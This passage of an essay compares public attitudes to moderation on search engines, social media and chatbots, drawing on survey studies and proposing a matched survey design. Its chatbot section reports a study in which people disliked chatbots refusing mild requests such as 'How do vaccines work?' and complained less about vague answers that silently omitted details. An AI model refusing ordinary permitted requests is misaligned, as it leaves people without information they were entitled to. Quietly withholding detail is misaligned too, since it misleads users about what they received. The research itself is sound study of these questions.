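Attitudes match less closely on trust. Urman and colleagues had predicted from social media research that people who trust search engines more would be more supportive of moderation, but this held for only three of the six combinations. The kind of trust also differed, because the earlier research was about trust in companies' decisions and the search survey was about trust in the results.

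Urman and colleagues describe their results on sex as broadly in line with two social media studies, but those studies disagree with each other, so the comparison is a poor test of whether attitudes to search and social media are alike. The differences between search and social media on age and education are just as uncertain, because the search survey was so small.

Overall support differs greatly, but probably not because of the platform. Urman and colleagues adapted their search survey's questions from Atreja and colleagues' study of news articles, so both offered the same three measures. Removal had 58% support in the search survey but only 12% in the article study, where about half of the articles were not misleading. In both studies, labels had the most support and removal the least.

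In the Reuters Institute's 2024 survey, the same people answered questions about search engines and social media, and majorities preferred platforms to governments in both cases. But the survey had no question about how much content the platforms should label or remove.

### Why search might be different

A social media feed shows people posts they didn't ask for, while a search engine responds to a request. Someone who searches for "bleach measles cure" may be a worried parent who needs protection from bad advice, or a nurse who wants to see what a patient has been reading. Removing pages that recommend bleach helps the parent but not the nurse. On social media, the same advice can reach people who had no interest in the subject, which makes removal easier to defend.

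People also tend to expect search engines to be neutral. Urman and colleagues cite research in which users saw them as impartial and trusted their results as much as journalism. This expectation could increase support for moderation, because a false page gains credibility from ranking high in the results, or reduce support if people see any interference with the ranking as bias.

Most people who use a search engine did not write the pages it lists, so moderation can only take away their access to a page. On social media, they can also lose their own posts or accounts. About one person in seven in Appel and colleagues' survey had lost a post, and support was 15 points lower among them than among everyone else. Even if losing a post caused that whole gap, it would lower average support by only about two points (15 ÷ 7), though fear of losing one could affect many more people.

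### What counts as downgrading?

Downgrading is harder to define in search because a search engine has to give every page a position. A page might rank fourteenth because few sites link to it, because it answers a slightly different question, or because the engine treats it as unreliable. Urman and colleagues count a low position as moderation only if the company specifically set up its ranking to lower sites because of the nature of their content.

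One way to apply this definition is to compare the page's rank with and without the penalty. Suppose a search engine scores a page about tap water at 0.80 for relevance, then subtracts 0.25 for poor credibility. If two other pages score above 0.80 and eleven score between 0.55 and 0.80, the penalty moves the page from third place to fourteenth.

Real search rankings may have no separate penalty for misleading or offensive pages that could be removed. According to Urman and colleagues, Google had 14,000 "quality raters" in 2022 who assessed, among other things, whether pages were offensive or contained misinformation. Google says their ratings don't directly affect the ranking but help it measure the quality of its results. If engineers prefer versions of the ranking that raters score highly, unreliable pages may rank lower without anyone writing a rule against them. It is unclear whether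 that would count as moderation or just as improving the search engine.

Social media companies also rank their feeds, so they face a milder version of this problem. People who post can compare the reaction to one post with the reaction to their earlier ones, but people using a search engine have no such baseline.

Downgrading may also be a harsher measure in search than on social media. Few people would see a link on the second or third page of results, since most clicks go to the top. The effect also depends on layout, because people rely less on the top positions when results appear in a grid instead of a list, according to research that Urman and colleagues cite. People who support "downgrading" on different platforms may therefore expect it to reduce a link's or post's audience by very different amounts.

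### Delisting pages of public interest

The law can also require search engines to hide pages that are neither misleading nor offensive. Under the EU's "right to be forgotten", people can ask a search engine to delist results from searches for their name. The European Data Protection Board's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (2026) explains that this doesn't delete the original page. A search for a surgeon's name might no longer bring up an old article about a botched operation, while a search for the hospital still could. According to Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview*, search engines must consider whether the information is "inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive" and whether the public has an interest in finding it.

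Lloyd and Umbach ran a vignette experiment on difficult cases involving information of public interest. Their representative sample included more than 20,000 people in five countries, some with an active right to be forgotten and some without. Respondents generally felt warmer towards a search engine that left the information in its results, but their reactions varied with the details of the case. People in countries with an active right to be forgotten knew more about the right, were more in favour of it, and were more likely to support delisting.

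Living under such a law may teach people to value delisting, or countries may adopt the law because people already value it. Warmth toward a search engine is also different from support for delisting, since someone may like a search engine more for keeping an article up but still accept that it sometimes has to delist one.

Google's research site lists Lloyd and Umbach's study among its own publications, and Google has a stake in the subject. It had received more than 880,000 delisting requests from EU residents by the time Pew Research Center reported an older survey on the issue. Evidence that people prefer search engines to leave pages up would help Google argue against delisting, although the greater support for delisting in countries that already require it is less helpful to its case. An independent team should therefore repeat the experiment.

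Pew's survey also suggests that people answer differently when the information is about them. Large majorities of Americans thought it was more important to keep things about themselves out of online searches than to be able to find useful information about others. People who use search engines can also be the subject of searches, which makes search a little more like social media.

### Autocomplete suggestions

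In interviews with 20 regular search engine users, Jhaver found broad agreement that companies should remove clearly inappropriate autocomplete suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content. Participants also wanted action on fake news and stereotypes about social groups, but found it hard to say where to draw the line. They saw moderation as a compromise between good information and access to diverse views.

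In twenty interviews, participants expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They also trusted search engines more, although they were losing confidence in how search engines moderate. This sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the comparison is useful because the same people considered both kinds of platform.

Their higher expectations may apply only to autocomplete. A suggestion appears before the user finishes typing, and no outside author seems responsible for it. Removing a suggestion also restricts users much less than removing a page from the results, since they can still type the full query.

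In other ways, participants wanted what many people want from social media: explanations, better ways to report suggestions, and personal tools such as word filters. Jhaver found that they drew on their experience of social media to imagine how search moderation should work. This gives some support to Urman and colleagues' conclusion, because people may apply the same ideas to search engines and social media.

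### Chatbots and AI-written answers

Chatbots resemble both search engines and social media. Users ask for information, as they do in search, but the software can also refuse their requests.

The 2024 survey by The Future of Free Speech in 33 countries found strong support for both governments and technology companies restricting generative AI. Larger shares of respondents wanted no regulation, or regulation by the companies alone, for social media than for AI. FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators* reports that no country had a majority in favour of letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and that at most 38% approved of deepfakes of politicians. These results go against the position of the article's author, who runs The Future of Free Speech and opposes such restrictions.

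In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) report March 2024 surveys of 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important several features were when they chose an AI service. Measures to prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content averaged 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany, while accuracy averaged 6.02 and 5.14. Women and people on the left rated both features as more important, as the social media research would suggest.

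Two results differ from those for social media. Americans cared more about preventing harmful output than Germans did, although Germans were much more willing to remove a hateful post in the ten-country survey. People who supported free speech more strongly gave slightly higher, rather than lower, ratings to accuracy and safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think an AI's output deserves the same protection as human speech.

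The wording may also explain this result, because respondents were choosing a service for themselves, which doesn't stop anyone else from using a less restricted one. In Jhaver and Zhang's survey, supporters of free speech also liked personal filters for social media. They might object to a rule that made every chatbot refuse the same requests.

People seem less keen on restrictions when a chatbot refuses their own request. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 chatbot responses to requests involving offensive language, false information, dangerous topics or privacy. Participants were asked to imagine a harmless or harmful motive for each request. They preferred full answers whatever the motive, and they disliked flat refusals. Vague answers that left out the useful details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

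The requests were mild, which probably made refusals seem unreasonable. One was "How do vaccines work?", and the harmful motive was to write a speech falsely claiming that vaccines don't work. The vague answers also gave no sign that anything was missing, so participants may have complained less because they couldn't see the restriction.

None of these three studies asked about the AI-written summaries above search results. People may hold a search engine more responsible for a false summary than for a link to a false page, because its own software wrote the summary.

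### How to test the match directly

Urman and colleagues suggest comparing attitudes to search engines and social media across several countries. To find out whether these attitudes match, researchers would need to show the same people the same items and randomly vary where each item appears. They could choose 60 web pages, ranging from harmless to seriously misleading or abusive, and show each respondent 12 of them. Six of the 12, chosen at random, would appear as search results and the other six as links in social media posts.

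The measures would have to mean the same thing in both settings. Downgrading could be described as "about 80% fewer people will see this", and respondents should be told that the page stays on the web even if the platform removes the link. Some people may notice the comparison and try to answer consistently, so a separate group should see only one setting.

Before judging any pages, respondents would answer matching questions about trust, independence and fairness for both kinds of platform, along with questions about their ideology and their views on free speech and harm. For each predictor, the analysis could use this model:

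Support = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*X* + *b*₃(*S* × *X*)

*S* is 1 for search and 0 for social media, and *X* is the predictor, measured from its average. *b*₁ is the difference in support between search and social media for a person with an average value of *X*, and *b*₃ shows whether the predictor matters more or less in search than on social media. If Urman and colleagues are right, *b*₃ should be close to zero for every predictor, even if people want more moderation in one setting than the other. Researchers should decide in advance how close to zero counts as a match, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

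Suppose support differs between the two ends of the ideology scale by 30 points for social media and 20 points for search. By a rough calculation, a study would need about 10,000 people to detect that 10-point gap if each judged one page, but only about 600 if each judged 12. It would need more if the platform affects some people's judgments much more than others', so 1,000 per country would be a sensible minimum.

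To help explain any difference, the study could also randomly ask respondents to imagine that they had searched for the page or come across it by chance, and that they or a stranger had written it. It should include countries with and without a right to be forgotten, since Lloyd and Umbach found that attitudes to delisting differ between them.
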